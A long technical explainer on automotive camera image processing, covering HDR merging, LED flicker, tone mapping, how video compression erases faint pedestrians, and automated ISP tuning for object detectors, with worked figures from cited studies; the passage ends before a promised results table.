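Most HDR methods combine a long exposure, which records shadows, with shorter ones that record highlights. The software converts the readings to a common brightness scale, then takes a weighted average that excludes saturated readings and usually gives noisier ones less weight.

A 12-bit sensor might merge exposures of 16 milliseconds and 1 millisecond. A dark coat reads 320 in the long exposure and 20 in the short one. Multiplying 20 by 16 also gives 320, but with much more noise, so the merged value comes mostly from the long exposure. A daylit sign clips at 4,095 in the long exposure and reads 2,500 in the short one, so its merged value is 2,500 × 16 = 40,000. The factor of 16 adds 24 dB to the sensor's 72 dB of dynamic range, and a third exposure 16 times shorter than the second would bring the total to 120 dB.

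The merged image is noisier just above the brightness where the short exposure takes over from the long one. If the long exposure saturates at 10,000 electrons, a surface just below that point has a signal 100 times its shot noise (40 dB). The value for a slightly brighter surface has to come from the short exposure, which collected only about 625 electrons, so its signal is 25 times the noise (28 dB). A white van can therefore be noisier than a grey one beside it.

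When the exposures are taken one after another, motion causes another fault. On the camera described above, a car crossing 20 metres ahead at 15 metres per second moves 23 pixels in 16 milliseconds. The merged image may take the car's headlamp from the short exposure and its bodywork from the long one, so the two no longer line up. Velichko (2024), who works for the chipmaker onsemi, writes in *Super-Exposure Pixels Mitigate LED Flicker in the Most Demanding Automotive Environments* that this also produces false colours.

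*AdaptiveAE* (2025) trains a program to choose the exposures and gains for merging while allowing for motion. The program takes up to 250 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds.

Split-pixel sensors avoid most of the delay by putting a large and a small photodiode in each pixel and exposing both at once. The large one records shadows, and the small one still works in bright light. In *ISETHDR*'s simulated night scene, lens flare saturated the large photodiodes over wide areas, but the small ones still captured a motorcyclist. The combined image also showed a deer in the dark part of the road.

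The small photodiode takes space from the large one, which hurts low-light performance, and light reaches the two at different angles, which shifts colours. According to Velichko, the signal-to-noise ratio at the switch between them is well below 25 dB in very hot cameras. onsemi's design keeps the ratio at 30 dB or more and stores overflowing charge inside the pixel, so one exposure can cover 120 dB of dynamic range. Because onsemi sells this alternative, buyers should ask suppliers of both designs for measurements at high temperature.

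Modulo sensors avoid multiple exposures. When a pixel reaches its maximum it starts again from zero, so an 8-bit pixel records a brightness of 300 as 44, and software works out how many times each pixel restarted. In *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025) found that the detector YOLOv10 did about as well on images processed this way as on HDR images, and much better than on saturated ones.

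The lens can also limit a camera to less dynamic range than its sensor is rated for. If the lens scatters a ten-thousandth of a headlamp's light across the frame, the scattered light obscures surfaces more than about 80 dB darker than the lamp, whatever the sensor's range. Onzon and colleagues noted in 2021 that such optical effects usually limit HDR cameras more than sensor noise does. HDR still helps with strong lights in general, and Kühr and colleagues used it to reduce the effect of deliberately blinding a camera.

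### Flickering lamps

LED headlamps, brake lights and traffic signals usually switch on and off many times a second. They look steady to people above about 90 cycles a second (Jamdar, 2026, *ISET-LFM*), but a camera's short exposure can fall entirely in the dark part of the cycle.

Velichko illustrates this with a lamp that is on for 1 millisecond in every 10. A camera that exposes for 0.1 milliseconds, as it might in bright sun, records the lamp as lit in about 11% of frames on average. At exactly 30 frames a second, the frames fall at only three points in the lamp's cycle, so the lamp is either lit in every third frame or, with a probability of about two in three, dark in all of them. A traffic light could then appear off for as long as the camera and lamp remain in step.

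The sensor also usually reads its rows one after another, so a pulse of light may register in only some of them and leave dark stripes across the image of a lamp or an electronic speed sign.

A 10-millisecond exposure always covers exactly one full pulse of this lamp, so the lamp's recorded brightness stays constant. In daylight, an ordinary pixel would saturate long before the exposure ended. Split-pixel sensors can use the small photodiode for the long exposure because it fills slowly, but moving objects still blur. Jamdar built a simulator for this trade-off between flicker and blur, with flicker-free versions of the same scenes, because public data of that kind were lacking.

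Flicker matters most for traffic lights. *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?*, by the self-driving software developer TIER IV, points out that recognising traffic lights depends on colour, which lidar and radar do not measure. A car therefore has no other main sensor to check the camera against.

*A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics* (Deegan, 2022) describes three flicker metrics from the IEEE's work on automotive image quality. One measures how much a flickering lamp's brightness varies, and another measures how well the camera reduces that variation. The third, the Flicker Detection Index, measures how well the camera distinguishes the lamp from its background. This index matters most for object detection because a change in the lamp's brightness harms detection less than the lamp's disappearance.

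### Fitting 24 bits into 8

After merging, a 24-bit value can be as high as 16,777,215, but most detectors take values from 0 to 255. Dividing every value by the same number would erase detail in the shadows. For example, if a pedestrian in the dark has a value of 10,000 and the road behind has a value of 30,000, linear scaling turns them into 0.15 and 0.46. Both round to 0, even though the road is three times as bright.

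A gamma curve with an exponent of 0.45 separates them:

output = 255 × (reading ÷ 16,777,215)<sup>0.45</sup>

The pedestrian becomes 9 and the road 15. Other global curves, which apply one formula to every pixel, make different compromises. *GC-ART* (2026), a paper on trained tone curves, lists two classic ones. The first is Reinhard's curve, L ÷ (1 + L), where L is the reading divided by a chosen mid-level (here 40,000). The second is a logarithmic curve, which in its simplest version divides log(1 + reading) by the logarithm of the full range. The table compares the dark pair with a bright pair that has the same three-to-one ratio.

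| Curve | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 million | 6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 30 | 91 |
| Gamma 0.45 | 9 | 15 | 98 | 161 |
| 8 times brighter, then gamma 0.45 | 23 | 38 | 250 | 255 |
| Reinhard | 51 | 109 | 250 | 253 |
| Logarithmic | 141 | 158 | 222 | 239 |

Brightening the image before the gamma curve makes the pedestrian easier to distinguish from the dark background, but all input values above about 2.1 million clip to 255, so a white van and the headlamp beside it become identical. Reinhard's curve separates the pedestrian from the background best, but leaves only three levels between the van and the headlamp. The logarithmic curve gives both pairs 17 levels of separation, but it turns a dark street pale grey, which would be unfamiliar to a detector that isn't retrained on such images.

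Curves that brighten shadows also amplify their noise. If the pedestrian's reading of 10,000 varies by 1,000, the output varies by 0.4 levels under the gamma curve, which rounding mostly hides, and by 1.5 levels under the logarithmic curve. The logarithmic curve also increases the contrast between pedestrian and road by almost as large a factor, so the choice of curve hardly changes how far the pedestrian stands out from the noise.

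### Local tone mapping and its halos

A global tone curve divides 256 output levels across the brightness range of the whole frame. Local tone mapping applies different curves to dark and bright regions, so each region can use more of the levels.

CLAHE, the most common version, builds a curve for each tile of the image from its histogram. Each brightness level gets a share of the output range in proportion to the number of pixels that have it. Suppose a 64 × 64 pixel tile shows an unlit road, and its 4,096 pixels are spread evenly across eight neighbouring levels. Without a contrast limit, CLAHE stretches those eight levels across the whole output range, so a one-level difference becomes 32 levels. This makes both faint outlines and noise much more visible.

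The clip limit caps this stretching. In the example, the average is 16 pixels per level, so a limit of 2 cuts every count to at most twice that, or 32. CLAHE spreads the 3,840 pixels it removed evenly over all 256 levels, which adds 15 to each. The eight road levels now have a count of 47 instead of 512, so a one-level difference becomes about 3 levels. CLAHE also blends the curves of neighbouring tiles to hide the seams.

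Programs define the clip limit differently, so a setting copied from one program into another can give a very different result. The Valeo engineers used values from 2 to 40, whereas Molloy and colleagues' software used a scale from 0 to 1.

Halos are the other common fault. Many local methods split the image into a blurred base layer and a detail layer, compress only the base, and add the two back together. If a tunnel wall has a brightness of 2 on a logarithmic scale and the daylight beside it has 8, halving the base layer changes them to 1 and 4 far from the edge. At the edge, the blurred base is 5 on both sides, and halving it gives 2.5. Adding back the detail (−3 for the wall and +3 for the daylight) gives −0.5 and 5.5. This creates a dark band along the wall and a bright band along the daylight, where a pedestrian might step out of the tunnel.

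Farbman and colleagues' method reduces halos by smoothing the base layer without blurring it across strong edges. It processes and recombines several layers, which *TGTM* (2024) describes as poorly suited to real-time use. Its settings may also need adjusting for each scene, which is impractical in a moving car.

### The Ghent study of detection-informed tone mapping

Shopovska and colleagues at Ghent University trained a network to tone-map images without such adjustments. One branch works at full resolution and handles edges and local contrast. Another shrinks the whole frame to 256 × 256 pixels and summarises its lighting in 64 numbers, much as a histogram would. The final layers combine the outputs of both branches into an ordinary colour image.

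The researchers trained their "detection-informed" network to reproduce a reference photograph, with penalties for wrong brightness and colour. They did not use the detector's errors in training. Instead, they applied knowledge about detection when preparing the training examples. They cropped 128 × 128 patches around labelled road users and brightened the night-time references so that the network would learn to make people visible in the dark.

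They had no large labelled set of HDR traffic images, so they started from 3,657 ordinary photographs and expanded their brightness range with a separate network. They added noise to the colour mosaic before demosaicing, so that demosaicing would spread the noise between pixels as in a real camera. They also darkened the shadows to imitate tunnels and glare, and varied the colour of the light. The network therefore learned to handle strong contrast without training on real HDR data.

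The main test used 372 real frames with 1,398 labelled people. An HDR camera with a 120 dB Sony sensor and a standard-range camera recorded the same scenes together. The researchers sorted the frames by hand into easy and hard lighting and ran a fixed YOLOv3 detector on each version. They scored it with F2, which combines precision and recall and favours recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

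A detector with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 has an F2 score of 0.78, while one with the two values reversed has an F2 score of 0.55. This metric suits pedestrian detection, where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

| Input to the detector | Easy light | Hard light |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-range camera | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| HDR camera, Farbman's method | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| HDR camera, trained tone mapping | 0.75 | 0.61 |

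In hard light, the trained method scored 0.07 (13%) higher than Farbman's and 0.20 (49%) higher than the standard-range camera. Using an HDR camera with Farbman's conventional method gave 0.13 of that 0.20 gain, so the HDR sensor is the better first purchase for a team on a small budget. In easy light, the two tone-mapping methods differed by only 0.02.

On simulated images in hard light, the network scored 0.44 with the special training examples and 0.37 without them, compared with 0.32 for Farbman's method. More than half of the improvement over Farbman's method therefore came from the choice of training examples. With strong noise, the network trained with those examples scored 0.34 and Farbman's method 0.22, because the network also removes some noise.

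The test on real images covers only people and one detector, and the researchers decided which frames counted as hard. YOLOv3 was trained on ordinary photographs, so a method that produces ordinary-looking pictures had an advantage that might shrink after retraining. An earlier study that Shopovska and colleagues review retrained three detectors on tone-mapped images, and most of the seven tone-mapping methods gave similar results. That study did not separate easy scenes from hard ones, whereas the Ghent team found the difference when it separated them.

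The larger obstacle is the amount of computation. The network has only 340,227 parameters, about 0.5% as many as YOLOv3, but it applies most of them at every pixel, so a 1.6-megapixel image takes about 290 billion operations, 46% of what YOLOv3 needs for the same image. On an 8.34-megapixel sensor running at 45 frames a second, the tone mapping alone would need about 68 trillion operations a second.

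### Faster tone mapping, and detectors that merge the exposures themselves

Later work has addressed this problem by training the tone mapper and detector together. *Real-Time Scene-Adaptive Tone Mapping for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tone mapper that first adjusts the overall brightness range, then enhances local detail independently of the scene's absolute brightness. The tone mapper processes 4K HDR frames in real time on NVIDIA's Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles, and it outperformed conventional tone mapping in difficult road scenes. The paper also presents an efficient way to adapt a detector trained on ordinary images, which is useful to teams that already have one. *Toward RAW Object Detection* (2023) likewise trains an image-dependent adjustment of HDR RAW data together with the detector.

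Global curves take even less computation, because the chip can look up each output value in a table. *GC-ART* uses a small network to choose the curve from the image's histogram, and trains it only on whether a classifier labels the image correctly. Since every pixel goes through the same curve, the method cannot create halos, but it also cannot brighten a pedestrian in shadow without brightening everything else that is equally dark. A classification test is a poor way to measure how much this matters for small objects.

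Onzon and colleagues' 2024 system processes each exposure separately in the detector's early layers instead of merging them into one image first. A trained module then sets the weight of each exposure at each place in the image. In a tunnel scene, it gave the shortest exposure more weight outside the tunnel and the longer ones more weight inside. The system scored 2.7 points higher than a detector that took a conventionally merged HDR image, and 2.3 points higher than one that used a neural network for the merging.

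This works only if the separate exposures reach the detector, and many automotive sensors merge them on the chip. Before choosing a sensor, a team that wants to try this should check whether it can output the exposures individually and whether the link to the car's computer can carry the extra data.

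## Choosing how far to compress the images

Lossy compression can erase a faint pedestrian that exposure and tone mapping have preserved. A driving system may compress images sent from the camera to the car's computer, recordings used to train later detectors, video for a remote operator, or frames sent to a cloud server for analysis.

### How much data one camera produces

An 8.34-megapixel sensor running at 30 frames a second with 12 bits per pixel produces

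8.34 million × 30 × 12 = 3.0 billion bits per second (3.0 Gbit/s)

One hour of video from one camera fills 1.35 terabytes, and an hour from eight such cameras fills almost 11. Storing finished sRGB images doubles these figures because they use 24 bits per pixel.

Wan, Park and Seok (2026), in *OASIS*, modelled a 4 Gbit/s in-car camera link of a type they say Tesla uses. That link could carry this camera's 12-bit RAW images but not 24-bit HDR ones, which need 6.0 Gbit/s.

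Mobile networks are far too slow to carry this video uncompressed. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) measured average upload speeds of 47 to 78 megabits per second (Mbit/s) on three 5G networks while driving around Minneapolis, in tests designed to find each network's top speed. Everyday speeds may be much lower. In *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026) found that almost 70% of their readings were below 10 Mbit/s. Fitting this camera's sRGB video into 10 Mbit/s means compressing it 600-fold. The delay also has to stay under about 100 milliseconds for people to steer a remote car well.

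Recordings have no such deadline, but there are far more of them. *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks* (Sakthi, Kerofsky and colleagues, 2024) says carmakers must store exabytes (millions of terabytes) of data for more than ten years. Video compression saves a lot of this space. *AdaptAV* (2026), which describes a way to update a car's vision models in the cloud, reports compressing a set of Waymo driving images from 286 gigabytes to 4.2.

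### How an encoder discards detail

JPEG compresses each image separately. The video formats H.264 (also called AVC), H.265 (HEVC) and H.266 (VVC) add prediction to a similar sequence of steps:

1. The encoder separates brightness from colour and usually stores one colour value for every four pixels. This halves the data, but a distant brake light one pixel wide then shares its colour with three neighbours.
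2. It divides the image into blocks, which are 8 × 8 pixels in JPEG and vary in size in video.
3. A video encoder predicts each block from pixels beside it or from a similar patch in another frame. It keeps only the difference, called the residual.
4. A frequency transform turns the 64 numbers in an 8 × 8 block into 64 coefficients. One gives the block's average, and the others give the strength of coarse and fine stripe patterns.
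5. Quantisation divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Most of the loss happens here.
6. The encoder packs the whole numbers into as few bits as possible. Zeros cost almost nothing.

In H.264 and H.265, the quantisation parameter (QP) runs from 0 to 51 and sets the step size:

step = 2<sup>(QP − 4) ÷ 6</sup>

The quantization step is 1 at QP 4 and doubles with every 6 points, reaching 8 at QP 22, 16 at QP 28 and 32 at QP 34. JPEG's quality setting scales a table of steps that are usually larger for fine patterns. In the most common software, the steps at quality 10 are 12.5 times those at quality 80. Some programs reverse the quality scale, so an engineer should check which direction means stronger compression.

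Predicting one frame from another saves the most data when little in the scene moves. An I-frame is compressed on its own, a P-frame stores changes from earlier frames, and a B-frame also uses later ones. Waiting for a later frame adds at least 33 milliseconds of delay at 30 frames a second, so live driving video normally omits B-frames. Prediction works less well from a moving car because the encoder models motion as blocks sliding sideways or up and down, while objects ahead grow as the car approaches and a fisheye lens distorts their shape.

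### How a pedestrian disappears from a block

In the night scene from the last section, the gamma curve gave a pedestrian a value of 9 and the road a value of 15. If the pedestrian is about 80 metres away and the frame from that section's 90° camera is shrunk to 640 pixels wide, the pedestrian is about 2 pixels wide and 8 pixels tall, the height of one 8 × 8 block.

If the encoder predicts plain road, the residual is −6 in the pedestrian's two columns and 0 elsewhere. Only four of the 64 coefficients are nonzero. The table shows these four after rounding at three QP settings, along with one row of the decoded block.

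| | Average | Coarse stripes | Medium stripes | Fine stripes | Decoded row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rounding | −12 | 15.7 | −12 | 6.5 | 15 15 15 9 9 15 15 15 |
| QP 16 (step 4) | −12 | 16 | −12 | 8 | 15 15 15 9 9 15 15 15 |
| QP 28 (step 16) | −16 | 16 | −16 | 0 | 14 16 14 8 8 14 16 14 |
| QP 34 (step 32) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 15 15 15 15 15 15 15 |

At QP 34, all four coefficients are smaller than half the quantization step, so they round to zero and the decoded image shows an empty road. The pedestrian may also be missing from the next frame, because the encoder predicts that frame from the decoded one and the same small residual rounds to zero again.

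A pedestrian who differed from the road by 20 levels would have coefficients more than three times as large and would survive compression at QP 34. Compression therefore removes small, faint objects but leaves large or high-contrast ones almost unchanged. Real encoders often round borderline values down to save bits, which can remove the pedestrian at a lower QP than in this example. The same rounding can erase faint patterns added by an attacker, so researchers have tried compression as a defence.

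### Where accuracy starts to fall

Sakthi and colleagues compressed images from two fisheye datasets and ran the detector YOLOv7 on them. WoodScape's images come from four cameras around a car, and FishEye8K's come from fixed traffic cameras. The table gives the results at QP 30.

| Codec | WoodScape: times smaller | WoodScape: mAP | FishEye8K: times smaller | FishEye8K: mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
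| No compression | 1 | 38.1 | 1 | 29.1 |
| H.265, each frame separately | 43.3 | 37.2 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| H.265, predicting between frames | 51.2 | 35.8 | 88.6 | 27.5 |
| H.264, predicting between frames | 41.7 | 37.2 | 74.1 | 27.9 |

Compressing at QP 30 lowered detection scores by 0.9 to 2.3 points. Below QP 20 the choice of codec made no significant difference, and the researchers concluded that images can shrink at least tenfold with negligible loss. *Influence of AVC and HEVC compression on detection of vehicles*, by Chan, Souvalioti and colleagues, found a similar limit for the detector Faster R-CNN. According to Sakthi and colleagues' summary of that work, compression had no significant effect below QP 29.

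QP predicts the loss in detection accuracy better than the compression ratio does. At QP 30, H.265 without prediction between frames made one dataset 43 times smaller and the other 14.5 times smaller, but the detector lost about one point on each. Neither dataset shows how much prediction between frames would reduce the data in a real car, because WoodScape's public frames are a second or more apart, too far for much prediction, and FishEye8K's cameras never move.

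Compression also harms tracking, which links detections of the same object across frames. In *Does Video Compression Impact Tracking Accuracy?*, Tanaka, Harell and Bajić (2022) took uncompressed test videos, compressed them with H.265 and scored a tracker built on YOLOv3. The score starts at 100 and falls with every missed object, false box and identity mix-up. They found a statistically significant but small loss even at QP 18, the lowest setting they tried. By their fitted formula, the loss is about 0.2 points at QP 18, 2.7 at QP 30 and 8.5 at QP 40. The videos were general test clips, not driving footage, but the loss grows as it does in the detection studies, slowly at first and then steeply.

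### Small objects go first

An average over classes can hide most of the damage from compression. In *Leveraging the Edge and Cloud for V2X-Based Real-Time Object Detection*, Hawlader, Robinet and Frank (2023) simulated a car that sends 1,280 × 1,280 pixel frames to a cloud server running a large version of YOLOv5. They controlled H.265 with the constant rate factor (CRF), which runs from 0 to 51 like QP but lets the encoder vary QP within the video. The table gives AP50 for each class.

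| Compression | Kilobytes per frame | Pedestrians | Vehicles | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,920 | 81 | 89 | 86 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 126 | 65 | 88 | 85 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 54 | 43 | 84 | 81 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 29 | 24 | 78 | 62 |
| H.265, CRF 0 | 220 | 68 | 83 | 83 |
| H.265, CRF 24 | 11 | 69 | 84 | 82 |
| H.265, CRF 30 | 4.7 | 51 | 82 | 82 |

JPEG at quality 80, a setting many people would consider good, lowered the vehicle score by 1 point and the pedestrian score by 16. The mean of the three classes fell by only 6. With H.265, the pedestrian score was about the same at CRF 0 as at CRF 24, although the CRF 0 frames were 20 times larger. The loss with H.265 was therefore probably caused by something other than quantisation, perhaps the reduced colour resolution.

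Compression can still be worthwhile despite the lost accuracy. Even with CRF 30, the cloud detector did better than the small detector that fitted on the car's own computer, which scored only 30 for pedestrians. But the simulated car stood still, had a 114 Mbit/s connection and was tested only in clear daylight scenes. Hawlader and colleagues measured a total delay of 30 milliseconds at CRF 24, while Fezeu and colleagues measured 37 milliseconds for the round trip to a nearby cloud server alone.

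Zhang and colleagues also found that JPEG-type compression of real nuScenes driving images reduced detection accuracy most for pedestrians and motorcycles. They used only 81 samples, so the ranking is more useful than the exact size of the losses. Sakthi and colleagues trained a detector on fisheye images compressed at QP 30 and tested it on uncompressed ones. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points in the centre and 1.4 points near the edges, where the lens distorts objects most.

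### What training on compressed images recovers

Fischer, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Neural Object Detection and Segmentation for Automotive Driving Scenario*, compressed street images from the Cityscapes set with H.266 at six QP settings from 22 to 47. They tested Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. They trained some networks on original and compressed images together, and trained others on originals first and then fine-tuned them on compressed images. The table compares both groups with networks trained only on originals, averaged over QP 22 to 37.

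| Training | Faster R-CNN: points gained | Faster R-CNN: bits saved at equal accuracy | Mask R-CNN: points gained | Mask R-CNN: bits saved at equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals plus H.266 images | 3.07 | 41% | 3.08 | 36% |
| Fine-tuning on H.266 images | 3.68 | 48% | 3.57 | 43% |
| Originals plus JPEG 2000 images | 2.01 | 27% | 2.38 | 28% |

Training on images in a different format, JPEG 2000, gave more than half of the gain but not all of it, so a team should train on the codec it will use. In one example at QP 42, a network trained with compressed images found small objects that the ordinary network missed. But the ordinary network still performed best on uncompressed images, so training with compressed images is a poor choice for a detector that will only receive uncompressed ones.

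Sakthi and colleagues measured a smaller benefit from training on compressed images. Compressing the test images at QP 40 lowered YOLOv7's score from 37.9 to 33.3, and training on images compressed at QP 30 raised it only to 34.0. Retraining cannot recover an object if compression has rounded all its coefficients to zero.

When stored training data is compressed, the detector learns from compressed images but runs on uncompressed ones. Training on frames compressed separately with H.265 at QP 20 caused a negligible loss, so QP 20 is a reasonable starting point for an archive. A team that may later retune its ISP should also store some RAW frames losslessly. The JPEG committee moved a suitable format for RAW data, a new JPEG XS profile for Bayer images, towards standardisation in July 2026, according to SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column* and the reports published with it. JPEG XS is a simple, low-delay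 format that could also suit camera links.

### Spending bits where the detector needs them

Designers have mostly tuned codecs for human viewers, and newer codecs save fewer bits at equal detection accuracy than at equal picture quality. In *Video Coding for Neural Object Detection Networks*, Fischer et al. (2020) found that H.266 needed 22 to 25% fewer bits than H.265 at equal picture quality, but only 5 to 14% fewer at equal detection accuracy. Switching off two of H.266's picture-smoothing filters saved 6% of the bits.

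Choi and Bajić (2017), in *High Efficiency Compression for Object Detection*, used a detector to allocate bits within each image. They ran the image through the first few layers of YOLO9000, whose filters respond to edges and textures. They gave a low weight to any filter that responded everywhere, because its response is little help in locating objects. They summed the weighted responses into an importance map, then lowered QP in important blocks and raised it elsewhere. On general photographs, this used 7% fewer bits than ordinary H.265 at equal mAP.

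With this approach, any object in a block the map misses becomes even harder to detect, because that block gets fewer bits. *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (2026) finds that selecting regions by a fixed threshold is the largest source of loss for tiny objects in aerial images. For every region, its method instead weighs the benefit of extra bits against how many are needed. It used 42.4% fewer bits than a tuned threshold-based coder at equal accuracy on tiny objects. Distant pedestrians pose a similar problem, but the saving may not be the same on road images.

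Wan and colleagues' OASIS adjusts compression while the car drives. The proposed sensor applies the frequency transform to each 8 × 8 block before digitizing the readings, then discards some of the 64 coefficients, starting with those for the finest patterns. Discarding 54 makes the data 6.4 times smaller. For the night pedestrian above, that would raise the two columns from 9 to about 11 and darken their neighbours, blurring the person instead of removing them. Because the sensor discards coefficients by fineness, regardless of their size, a faint object loses the same share of its contrast as a strong one.

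After each frame, a controller calculates

score = (coefficients discarded)<sup>α</sup> × average confidence

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly it favours compression. If the last change raised the score, the controller continues in the same direction; otherwise it reverses. On driving images from the BDD100K set, the data shrank 5.3 times while AP50 fell from 76.5 to 76.0. On videos of pedestrians, H.264 at the same 5.5-fold compression found slightly more people, but the encoding, transfer and decoding took 17.7 milliseconds, against 4.5 for OASIS and 12.4 with no compression. Wan and colleagues estimated the sensor's behaviour from a 128 × 128-pixel test chip and have not built the full-size version.

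The controller relies on average confidence, which rose from 0.62 to 0.82 in an earlier example when a detector lost two hard-to-see pedestrians. With this formula, that loss alone would raise the score by about a third and push the controller towards more compression. Wan and colleagues defend the measure by showing that confidence correlates closely with precision, but precision doesn't account for missed objects. In the pedestrian videos, their system raised precision from 80.8 to 81.2% but lowered recall from 72.9 to 70.8%. A carmaker could reduce this risk by capping compression at a level it has tested on labelled frames.

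### Standards for machine viewers

The standards group MPEG has nearly finished a format called Video Coding for Machines, which reached the draft stage in January 2026 (MPEG, 2026) and the final draft stage in October (SIGMM Records). It wraps tools for machine analysis around an ordinary codec such as H.265 or H.266. An encoder can shrink frames, send fewer of them or use more bits for chosen regions, and the receiver enlarges the frames or synthesises the missing ones before analysis. For driving, leaving out frames is the riskiest of these tools, because anything visible only in a missing frame is lost.

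A companion standard, Feature Coding for Machines, reached the draft stage in October. The car runs the first layers of a network and sends their compressed output to a server, which runs the rest. A team using this method would have to check that updating the software on one side doesn't break the other. Sullivan, who chairs MPEG's parent committee, also listed a technical report on tuning existing codecs for machine analysis, planned for mid-2026. The report may be more useful to a team whose chip already contains an H.265 encoder.

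### Setting a compression limit

The published results suggest starting near QP 20 and treating QP 30 as a point where losses are already likely. They can't set the limit for a particular car, because most come from daylight images and average over objects of all sizes. A team can find its own limit as follows:

1. **Choose the smallest object that matters.** At 100 km/h, a car that reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 92 metres to stop. A person half a metre wide at that distance covers about 10 pixels in the 3,848-pixel frame, or fewer than 2 if the system shrinks the frame to 640 before compressing it.
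2. **Record night video that no lossy codec has touched.** Tanaka and colleagues explain that compressing a video twice combines both sets of errors, so a second round doesn't show the effect of the first. The clips should run at the car's real frame rate and include dark clothing, rain and traffic lights.
3. **Use the real encoder and the deployed detector.** The team should run the video through the car's ISP, then compress it at every second QP value from 16 to 40, without B-frames if the live system cannot use them.
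4. **Count the objects that disappear.** For each QP, the team lists the small pedestrians, cyclists and lights that the detector found in the uncompressed video and lost after compression, at the confidence threshold the car will use. It should count the centre and edges of a fisheye image separately, and check whether the colours of traffic lights are still correct.
5. **Fix the acceptable loss before looking at the results.** If none of 300 independently recorded pedestrians disappears, the true loss rate is probably below 1%. Three hundred frames of the same person provide much weaker evidence.
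6. **Retrain if the limit is too strict.** The team can train on images from the same codec and repeat the test on both compressed and uncompressed video.
7. **Cap QP, even when the bitrate is limited.** An encoder that must hit a fixed bitrate raises QP when the scene gets complicated, such as at a busy junction. When the network slows down, the system should send fewer frames, or hand control back to the car and slow it down, before it exceeds the tested QP.

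## Tuning an ISP for a detector instead of a viewer

An engineer who knows how noise filtering, tone mapping and compression each affect a detector still has to choose values for all the ISP's registers together. Doing this by hand takes experts weeks or months and can cost more than $50,000 per camera, according to *Optimizing Image Processing for Computer Vision*, a case study by Algolux, which sells tuning software. The experts have to repeat the work whenever the lens or sensor changes.

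A program can tune the ISP automatically by searching for settings that raise a score, usually a detector's AP on labelled RAW images. Most researchers keep the detector fixed during the search, so a team can use this method to adapt images to a detector it cannot retrain, such as one bought from a supplier.

### Too many settings and no gradients

In 2020, Mosleh, Sharma and colleagues tuned 28 registers of Arm's Mali-C71 ISP in *Hardware-in-the-loop End-to-end Optimization of Camera Image Processing Pipelines*. Most of these registers take 256 values and some take several thousand, giving about 10<sup>80</sup> combinations.

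Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than an ISP, but training can compute a gradient, which shows which way to move each number to reduce the error. A hardware ISP has no usable gradient because the maker keeps the formulas secret, the registers take only whole numbers, and some of them switch between two algorithms. AP also changes in jumps, because a predicted box either passes the overlap threshold or fails it.

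Tuning one stage at a time shrinks the search but misses how the stages interact. Mosleh and colleagues tested this with the YOLOv3 detector and a simulated ISP with six tunable stages. One pass through the stages, fixing each before tuning the next, raised the detector's score from 15 to 20. Tuning all the stages together gave 39, and an expert who tuned the ISP for human viewers reached 35. Further passes through the stages might have closed part of the gap.

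### Searching with the real chip

Mosleh and colleagues put the hardware itself inside the search, so they needed no knowledge of its formulas. They used a variant of CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which works as follows:

1. The team records and labels a small set of RAW images.
2. The program draws a group of candidates at random around a starting point. Each candidate is a complete set of register values. For 28 registers, a group has 40 candidates.
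3. The ISP processes every image with each candidate's settings, and the fixed detector runs on the results.
4. The program ranks the candidates by score, then moves the centre of the group towards the best and away from the poor ones.
5. It also changes the shape of the group. If good candidates tend to combine strong sharpening with a strong noise filter, the next group varies those two settings together. The covariance matrix is the table that records which settings vary together.
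6. The program draws a new group and repeats the process until the score stops improving.

Suppose four candidate values for a single register, scaled from 0 to 1, are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, ranked from best to worst. Mosleh and colleagues' formula drops the worst quarter and gives the others weights of 1, ⅓ and −⅓. The new centre is 0.3 + 0.4 ÷ 3 − 0.6 ÷ 3 = 0.23, which lies past the best candidate, on the side away from the worse ones. When a candidate beats every earlier one, the program moves the centre to that candidate instead of using this average.

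Only the ranking affects the next step, so jumps in AP don't disrupt the search. Ranking also helps when there are two goals. Mosleh and colleagues ranked each candidate on precision and on recall separately, then scored it by the worse of the two ranks. A candidate that comes 1st on precision and 30th on recall therefore ranks below one that comes 8th and 10th.

The program also differs from standard CMA-ES in two other ways. Before the main search, it samples the whole range of every register and enlarges the region where good candidates turned up, while keeping the rest available to search. It also adds a little random variation to each candidate, because otherwise a tightly packed group can round to identical register values. On simulated RAW versions of the KITTI driving images, this variant scored 75, compared with 69 for standard CMA-ES and 68 and 60 for two other general-purpose search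 programs.

Most of the tuning time goes to running the ISP and detector on every tuning image for every candidate. In a test that tuned a simulated ISP for picture quality, the search settled within 5,000 candidates. With 60 images, that would mean processing 300,000 frames, which takes just under three hours at 30 frames a second. Algolux reports 4,000 to 8,000 candidates per project and tuning sets of several hundred to a few thousand images. Running 8,000 candidates on 1,000 images would take about three days at the same speed, consistent with the company's estimate of a few days.

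Mosleh and colleagues found that about 100 images are enough to tune an ISP, because it has far fewer parameters than a detector. The images still have to cover the conditions the car will encounter. ISPs normally store different parameter values for low and high sensor gain, so a tuning set without night scenes leaves the high-gain values used at night untested.

### How large the gain really is

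For the main test, Mosleh and colleagues collected 500 RAW street images with a Sony sensor, in daylight, darkness, rain, snow and tunnels. They tuned the Mali-C71 on 60 of them and tested it on the other 440, using Faster R-CNN to find cars and pedestrians. The table shows AP50 for this test and for two larger ones with a simulated ISP.

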